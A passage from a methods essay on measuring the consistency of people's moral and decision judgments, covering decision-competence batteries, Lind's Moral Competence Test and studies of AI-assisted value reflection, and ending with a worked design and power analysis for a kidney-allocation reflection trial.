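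The overall score was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.50 over 11 years, or 0.33 after controlling for cognitive ability. The two consistency tasks contributed little to this stability. Their youth versions were unreliable, with alphas of 0.19 for framing and 0.45 for risk perception, so their correlations over time could hardly have exceeded 0.36 and 0.54. The observed correlation was about half of that maximum for framing and far below it for risk perception.

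### Evictions, speeding tickets and intelligence

The same researchers wrote an inventory of 41 bad outcomes that better decisions might prevent, from blisters after sunburn to bankruptcy. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015) compares these outcomes with scores on the battery for 360 people in Pittsburgh. Of the 41 outcomes, 33 were less common among high scorers. Eviction and loan foreclosure were among the outcomes still strongly linked to low scores after the researchers controlled for age and socio-economic status. But high scorers were more likely to have had over $5,000 of credit card debt and to have got lost while driving.

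UBC Sauder's *Adult – Decision Making Competence (ADMC)*, an entry in a Canadian business school's catalogue of tests, gives a correlation of 0.29 between the competence battery and the Decision Outcome Inventory, which means the battery accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The same entry gives a correlation of 0.61 between the battery and Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning. UBC Sauder's *Decision Outcome Inventory (DOI)* gives a correlation of only 0.13 between the inventory and Raven's matrices. Combining the three figures leaves a correlation of about 0.27 between competence and outcomes among people with equal Raven's scores, so reasoning ability explains little of the link.

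Bavolar reports that in the original study, five of the six tasks were related to life outcomes, and the exception was resistance to framing. The battery's link to real life therefore doesn't support using invariance measures in particular as a sign of good judgment. The outcomes are also self-reported and mostly concern the participant's own interests, such as avoiding eviction, so they are a poor guide to how well someone would choose between two kidney patients.

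### Failed checks in health surveys

Health economists run choice experiments much like the kidney studies, except that participants usually choose treatments or services for themselves. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* (Johnson, Yang and Reed, 2019) draws on summaries from 21 researchers who ran a free testing program on 55 data sets. Participants failed stability checks most often. Only three summaries included a transitivity test, and none of those recorded a failure. Accidental errors alone usually produce some intransitive choices, so the comparisons in these tests were probably easy. The researchers volunteered their results, and those with messy data may have been less willing to do so.

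Failure rates for a repeated choice vary widely. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, an Australian survey, 77% of 161 responses passed, which implies an error rate of about 0.13. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, only 58% of choices matched, when roughly 45% would match by chance if the two main options were equally popular. The overall share choosing each option in the Kenyan study barely changed between the two rounds.

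Dominance checks, in which one option is better in every respect, produce fewer failures. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* reviewed 112 experiments, of which 28 included such a check. Between 0% and 21% of participants chose the worse option. The reviewers also calculated how many failures random error would produce in 15 of these choices, and only two of the 15 had significantly more failures than that.

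Researchers can't easily tell from one or two checks whether the same people fail them. Suppose a tenth of a sample toss a coin on every item, while everyone else has an error rate of 0.10 on ordinary choices and fails a dominance check 2% of the time. About 21% of the sample will answer a single repeated item inconsistently, and three quarters of them will be careful participants. About 7% will fail the dominance check, and three quarters of them will be coin-tossers. The correlation between the two failures is only 0.13, even though the coin-tossers contribute substantially to both. A weak correlation between single checks therefore doesn't rule out a common cause, and researchers need several items of each kind to detect one.

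One study with a moral tradeoff, *Extracting preference relations from data*, did use many items. Its 66 participants each compared policies that differed in deaths and in economic damage, and in 84 of the comparisons one policy was plainly better. Participants chose the better policy 98% of the time. If everyone had been equally likely to fail, about 18% of people would have had a perfect record, but 64% did. The failures were concentrated in a minority, including one person who chose the worse policy in more than half of these comparisons.

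A participant who fails a check may have misread the task or reversed the scale, but others have reasons for their answers. When MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, questioned the 34 of 201 participants who had failed a check, around 40% gave explanations other than inattention or a shortcut. They recommend treating failures as unexpected answers that call for further questions.

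### The search for someone who paid

Incoherence could be a general trait without leading to worse decisions. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that violating rules such as transitivity harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive choice, none of which showed a person being exploited repeatedly. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the rule they violate, four tested whether reversals cost people money. In one of those four, reversals fell from a third of choices to below 5% after nine rounds of trading that exploited them. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of harmful incoherence and received ten suggestions, only one of which they thought worth a closer look.

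They also argue that sensible behaviour can break the rules. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. Adding an apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which one standard rule of consistency forbids. A defender of the rule can answer that taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, which would make the guest's choices consistent with the rule. But a researcher can draw that distinction only if they already know what the guest cares about.

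Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their probability estimates had zero correlation with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. With 125 people, the true correlation could still be as large as about 0.18 in either direction. The men's beliefs also did not explain whether they took the test, so the study could hardly have shown that incoherent beliefs lead to worse decisions.

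### What the search leaves out

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence harms people does not show that it is harmless. Researchers had mostly not looked for such harm. Where they did, people made fewer preference reversals after a trader had taken advantage of them, so incoherence harmed them until feedback corrected it. Participants in value-elicitation studies get no such feedback. If their person trade-offs are inconsistent, for example, any harm falls on patients rather than on the participants.

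Arkes and colleagues think consistency matters where it serves a goal such as equal treatment. They cite an experiment in which 45% of legal professionals found a defendant guilty when the DNA evidence was presented as conditional probabilities, compared with 32% when it was presented as frequencies. A similar concern about unequal treatment would arise if the wording of a survey determined which of two patients got priority.

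The strongest reply is mathematical. Suppose someone estimates a 30% chance of having a car accident next year and a 60% chance of not having one. The score for a pair of estimates is its squared distance from what happens, so lower is better.

| Estimates | Score if there is an accident | Score if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 0.850 | 0.250 |
| 35% and 65% | 0.845 | 0.245 |

Every incoherent pair of beliefs has a nearby coherent pair that is more accurate whatever happens. Moving only halfway towards that pair also improves accuracy, which matters for people who can't make all their beliefs fit together. The philosophers Glauco De Bona and Julia Staffel have developed this argument for partial coherence.

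This result is compatible with the zero correlation among economists. It shows that people can become more accurate by repairing their own estimates in the right direction, whereas the correlation compares different people, who may be coherent but wrong. The gain here is also tiny compared with the error that remains if the accident happens. For a value-elicitation study, this is a reason to show participants their own conflicts rather than rank them by how few they have. But this reasoning assumes there is a fact to be accurate about. In the kidney case, the closest substitute is what the participant would think after considering the matter properly.

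### Lind's Moral Competence Test

The psychologist Georg Lind built a consistency score specifically for moral judgment. In *Moral competence and the democratic way of living*, Lind counts judging and acting by one's own moral principles among the abilities that democracy depends on. The Moral Competence Test presents two dilemmas, one of them about a doctor who helps a dying patient to end her life. For each dilemma, participants rate six arguments in favour of what was done and six against, from −4 to +4. Each set of six has one argument for each of Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment up to universal principles. The score is the percentage of the variation in a person's 24 ratings that comes from differences between the stages:

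C = 100 × 4 Σ (stage average − overall average)² / Σ (rating − overall average)²

Each stage has four arguments, two on each side, so a person gets a high score by rating the arguments at each stage alike, including those whose conclusion they reject. For example, the third benchmark responder used to illustrate the scoring rates the six stages −2, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 2, then adds two points to arguments on their own side and subtracts two from the rest.

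| Responder | C-score |
|---|---|
| Accepts every argument for their own side and rejects the others | 0 |
| Rates at random | 22 on average |
| Weighs both the stage and the side | 33 |
| Weighs only the stage | 100 |
| Accepts only arguments about avoiding punishment | 100 |

Unlike the six measures, the test detects whether people can recognise a good argument against their own view. But it gives full marks for any fixed preference among the stages, including a preference for the crudest. It also assumes that arguments of the same stage are equally good, so a participant who rejects one because it contains a factual error loses points.

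Random answers give an average score of 22, which follows from the test's design (5/23, for six stages and 24 ratings). Individual random scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 12, so a single person's score is hard to interpret. Lind regards the test as an experiment in questionnaire form and doubts that conventional models of reliability suit it, but anyone comparing two people still needs to know how much their scores could differ by chance.

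Lind (2020) writes that all studies so far have confirmed the assumptions behind the test, and recommends it for evaluating moral education. But in two American samples totaling 772 people, although ratings of the stages fitted Lind's theory, people with higher C-scores had less democratic attitudes and were more dogmatic after controlling for which stages they preferred. This is less surprising given that someone who applies a single principle to everything scores 100. Faiciuc (2023) ran three studies of impartial benevolence and concluded that a rival questionnaire on moral reasoning may reflect it better than Lind's test does.

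Lind also developed a method of classroom discussion to raise moral competence, and has reported higher scores after it. Participants finish by naming the best argument they heard from the other side, which is close to what the test scores, so the gains could come from practice. Careless answers could also raise scores. If a class starts with an average of 12 because most students rate arguments by side, and some answer the second test at random, the average will rise towards 22. A training study can guard against both problems by randomly assigning some students to a different lesson, repeating a few arguments to catch random answers, and testing everyone on a task that wasn't practised in the discussions.

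## Combining the measures in a study of AI-assisted reflection

The six measures have different blind spots, so a study that uses several of them can catch problems that any one would miss.

| Measure | Data needed | Score | Random responder | Detects | Main blind spot | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat stability | Same item twice | Flip rate | 50% | Slips, close calls, changed views | Which of these it was | Remember the first answer |
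| Wording and order | Reworded items and exact repeats | Extra changes | 0 points | Reliance on phrasing | Cues that every version keeps | Barely reword the items |
| Transitivity | Every pair in a set | Cyclical trios | 25% | Lack of a ranking | Crude rankings | Use one feature |
| Quantitative tradeoffs | Linked rates or budgets | Gap or efficiency index | Must be simulated | Conflicting weights | Evenly shrunken rates | Always answer "equal" |
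| Preference reversals | Same options, two modes | Share reversed | 50% | Reliance on the mode | Untested modes | Use lopsided pairs |
| Scope sensitivity | Several quantities | Elasticity | 0 on average | Ignored numbers | What size is right | Raise answers with any number |

Someone who answers at random has a high flip rate but gets a perfect score for wording, because their answers change as often on exact repeats as on reworded items. Researchers who report only the wording score could mistake random answers for consistent ones.

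### What the pilots measured

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 people, representative of the US in age, sex and politics. Participants picked a difficult question for a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and discussed what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering. GPT-4 condensed each person's answers into a "values card". Participants then read three stories GPT-4 wrote, in which a person moved from one card's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards, and they called the result a moral graph.

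Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and 89% thought their card was placed fairly in the graph. But participants went through the process only once, so these figures don't show how many would have produced a similar card a week later.

The researchers call the graph coherent because it contained only one small cycle. That is weak evidence, because the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, so it covered at most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs. If the arrows had been placed at random, only about two trios of values would have had all three pairs compared. The graph also pools many people's votes, and someone who judges three stories has little chance to contradict themselves. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by giving a random half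 of participants a story about the reverse move.

Participants also chose which cards would be wise to apply to their question, picking 38.2% of the cards that people had written for that question and 38.3% of those written for other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but participants who paid no attention to the question would have produced the same result. Adding a few cards that clearly suit one question and not another would distinguish the two explanations.

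In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty participants texted a chatbot for a month, and the AI system then predicted their answers to a standard values questionnaire. Its predictions agreed moderately with their answers overall, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. After a two-hour interview, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. To judge the predictions, a reader would need to know how well people's answers predict their own answers when they retake the questionnaire. If retest reliability were 0.80, even predictions that matched everyone's true scores would correlate with their answers at only √0.80, or about 0.89.

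*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the closest existing trial to a test of neutral reflection. In the trial, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. After each piece of advice, everyone filled in part of a values questionnaire.

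Compared with the readers, people who had talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal values such as achievement and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next dilemma, minutes later and without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. A study that measured values only straight after the conversation would have recorded a change that didn't last. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not reliably predict who shifted, so asking them whether the conversation was helpful would not reliably show whether it had affected their values.

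Rahman and colleagues used a different one of three matched question sets each time, which kept participants from copying their earlier answers. But because no question was repeated, they could not calculate a flip rate to test whether the conversations made answers steadier. The chatbot groups also spent about four minutes longer than the readers on the second dilemma, which could explain some of the shift.

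Two other experiments retested people on the same items, but used chatbots built to persuade. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed all 20 a week later with a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot, and judged them alone again after two more weeks. Straight after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leanings and 0.98 in utilitarian ones. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but participants had discussed every dilemma on the final test, so they could have been remembering verdicts from those discussions.

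In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and to 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of acts that participants discussed with a chatbot that made no moral argument stayed near 5.4.

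Random error would move ratings in the same directions, because unusually low ratings tend to be higher the next time and unusually high ones lower. Initial ratings averaged about 6.1. If first and second ratings correlated at 0.66, as they did for sacrificial dilemmas a week apart, ratings of 3.2 would rise on average to about 4.2 without any chatbot. Ratings made minutes apart probably correlate more strongly, and Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this explanation. The steady average in the neutral condition can't rule it out, because rises from low ratings and falls from high ones cancel out. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random for every act would have avoided the problem.

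Trials of Socratic chatbots, which ask questions to draw out people's reasoning, have mostly measured outcomes other than moral consistency. Mahjabin and Baten (2026) studied intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, in an experiment with 400 people. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In one of them, a Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions on gun regulation related to mental health more than reflective writing did. If the dialogue had only made people's answers more erratic, extreme positions would also have moved towards the middle, since they could not move in the other direction. Repeated items would show whether that happened.

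*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports that people who discussed design decisions in groups with AI agents gained 1.43 standard deviations in awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 in reasoning about consequences. These are before-and-after comparisons on rating scales, so some of the gain could come from practice or from participants wanting to show they had learned something.

### A design with two arms and three sessions

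Suppose researchers want to know whether reflecting with an AI assistant helps people think about who should get a kidney. They randomly assign participants to two arms, and everyone takes part in three sessions:

- In session 1, everyone answers a questionnaire alone.
- In session 2, a few days later, one arm spends 40 minutes discussing four kidney cases with the assistant. The other arm spends 40 minutes planning a holiday with the same assistant. Everyone then answers the questionnaire alone.
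- In session 3, two weeks later, everyone answers it once more without having used the assistant that day.

The questionnaire has 58 questions, about as many as a session of the earlier kidney studies. Ten items appear twice per session, with the patients' sides swapped at random. Each of the ten also has a reworded version and a contrast partner, which changes a feature the participant named as important at the start. Each of these appears once. Another ten questions cover every pair among five patients, to test for cycles. The last eight are the four discussed cases, shown twice each. The assistant never sees the other items, so they test whether the reflection carried over to new cases. Exchange rates and matching questions would need a longer questionnaire.

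Every item has an "I can't decide" button, followed by a question about which patient the participant would pick if they had to. Without that follow-up, the button can distort the flip rate. Suppose people flip on 5% of repeats for six easy items and 30% for four hard ones, an average of 15%. If the assistant encourages them to press the button on the hard items, and the researchers score only the remaining answers, the flip rate drops to 5% even though people are no more consistent than before. Using the follow-up answers keeps all ten items in the score, and the researchers can report separately how often people pressed the button.

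### What 120 people can show

Let p be the flip rate, m the number of repeated items, and ρ the correlation between flips on different items by the same person. It is zero if flipping on one item says nothing about whether the person will flip on the next. The variance of one person's flip rate is

p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

With a flip rate of 15%, ten items and a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.1275 × 2.8 / 10 = 0.0357. For 60 people per arm:

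standard error per arm = √(0.0357 / 60) = 0.024

standard error of the difference = √2 × 0.0244 = 0.034

smallest difference detectable with 80% power = 2.8 × 0.0345 = 0.097

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Each arm's flip rate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the study can reliably detect a difference of about 10 points between arms.

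A fall from 15% to 5% is a large effect, since it would require the error rate to drop from about 8% to under 3%. More items would not help much. With 20 repeated items, the detectable difference is still 9 points, and no number of items can bring it below 8, because people differ in how often they flip. Doubling the number of people brings it down to 7 points, and detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 225 people per arm. An easier improvement is to adjust for each person's flip rate in session 1. If people's tendency to flip is otherwise stable, this alone reduces the detectable difference from 10 points to about 7.

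Treating each arm's 600 repeated pairs as independent would understate the standard error as 1.5 points instead of 2.4 and raise the test's false-positive rate from the intended 5% to about 24%.

These figures are for people who finish. In the larger kidney study, by Keswani and colleagues, only about a third of the people who passed every attention check completed at least three sessions. Researchers who expect 80% to return should recruit 75 people per arm and check whether more people drop out of one arm than the other.

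The researchers can also estimate lasting changes of view by comparing answers in sessions 1 and 3 and applying the correction for slips. Suppose 29% of answers differ in the reflection arm and 22% in the neutral arm, with a flip rate of 15% within sessions. The corrected figures are 20% (0.14/0.70) and 10% (0.07/0.70). Reflection would have changed people's views on an extra 10% of items, but with 60 people per arm the study would have less than a 50% chance of detecting that difference.

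Testing six scores in two sessions gives 12 chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 46% of the time. Researchers should therefore name one or two main outcomes in advance, such as the flip rate and the response to contrast pairs in session 3, and treat the rest as exploratory.

### Reading the scores together

The table gives the likeliest explanation for some patterns in the reflection arm, compared with the neutral arm.

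| Flips on new items | Response to contrast pairs | Two weeks later | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Same or stronger | Lasts | Clearer views |
| Fewer | Weaker | Lasts | A simple rule |
| Fewer | Same or stronger | Fades | Short-lived focus |
| Same, but fewer on discussed cases | Same | Fades | Remembered verdicts |
| More | Same or stronger | Flips fall again | Views still changing |

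The second pattern is easy to mistake for success. Suppose that before the reflection, participants flip on 15% of repeats, and their real view changes on 80% of contrast pairs. Allowing for slips, their answers change on

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%

of contrast pairs. If reflection only made them more careful, and the flip rate fell to 5%, this figure should rise to 77%. If it falls to 50% instead, the corrected figure is (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 50%. Participants have become steadier, but features that used to change their view on four contrast pairs in five now do so on only half.

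Participants may have decided that some of those features shouldn't count. The researchers can check by asking them again in session 3 which features matter. If participants still name years of life gained but their choices no longer depend on it, they are probably using a shortcut.

A combined score can hide all of this. Suppose the researchers average four percentages: repeats answered the same way, reworded items answered the same way, trios without a cycle, and contrast pairs on which the answer changed. For simplicity, assume that wording has no effect and that everyone has a ranking.

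| Participants | Repeats | Rewording | Trios | Contrast pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 85% | 85% | 92.5% | 71% | 83.4% |
| After, more careful | 95% | 95% | 97.5% | 77% | 91.1% |
| After, following a simple rule | 95% | 95% | 97.5% | 50% | 84.4% |

The people who adopted a simple rule get a slightly higher combined score than before, even though their response to contrast pairs fell by 21 points. The first three scores all improve when people make fewer slips, so the average counts the same improvement three times. Giving contrast pairs more weight would reverse the result in this example, but the researchers would have to decide how to weigh steadiness against responsiveness. Reporting the scores separately leaves that decision to the reader.

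### When the questions depend on earlier answers

An AI assistant could also choose the questions. In active learning, an algorithm uses a person's earlier answers to pick the next comparison, so it can estimate their weights from fewer questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes a version in which a language model reads the exchange so far and writes a question meant to reveal the most. Moral reasoning was one of its test areas.

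Active learning usually assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when preferences change. They simulated people who weighed several features of each option and compared two active learning methods with randomly chosen questions. Partway through, the simulated people switched to a single feature, went from one feature to many, or adopted entirely new weights.

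With five features, the better of the two methods, which uses Bayesian statistics, usually recovered and outperformed random questions within 10 to 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because their earlier questions were aimed at preferences that the person no longer held. Researchers who run a reflection study hope to produce this kind of change.

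The Bayesian method's advantage also depended on the source of the noise. It persisted even at high noise levels when simulated people weighed the features the same way each time but made mistakes in answering, but it nearly always disappeared when their weights varied between questions. Both methods also lost much of their advantage when people relied on features that the survey left out. The researchers suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, but choosing the right remedy requires knowing beforehand how people's preferences are likely to change.

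Active learning causes a separate problem for consistency measures, because the most informative questions are often close calls. In the Bradley–Terry model, a participant whose weights favour Patient A by 2 on the log-odds scale picks A 88% of the time and flips on 21% of repeats. If the weights favour A by only 0.4, the same participant flips on 48%. An algorithm that estimates someone's weights quickly will soon select mostly close calls. If reflection gives people clearer weights, the algorithm may estimate them sooner and select closer calls, so the reflection arm could have the higher flip rate.

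Cycles can disappear for a similar reason. If a participant chooses A over B and B over C, an algorithm may infer that they prefer A to C and skip that comparison. The data will then contain no cycle, even if the participant would have chosen C over A.

A study can still use active learning to estimate weights, as long as it measures consistency on a separate set of items. That set should be the same in both arms, and neither the algorithm nor the assistant should use the answers to choose later questions.
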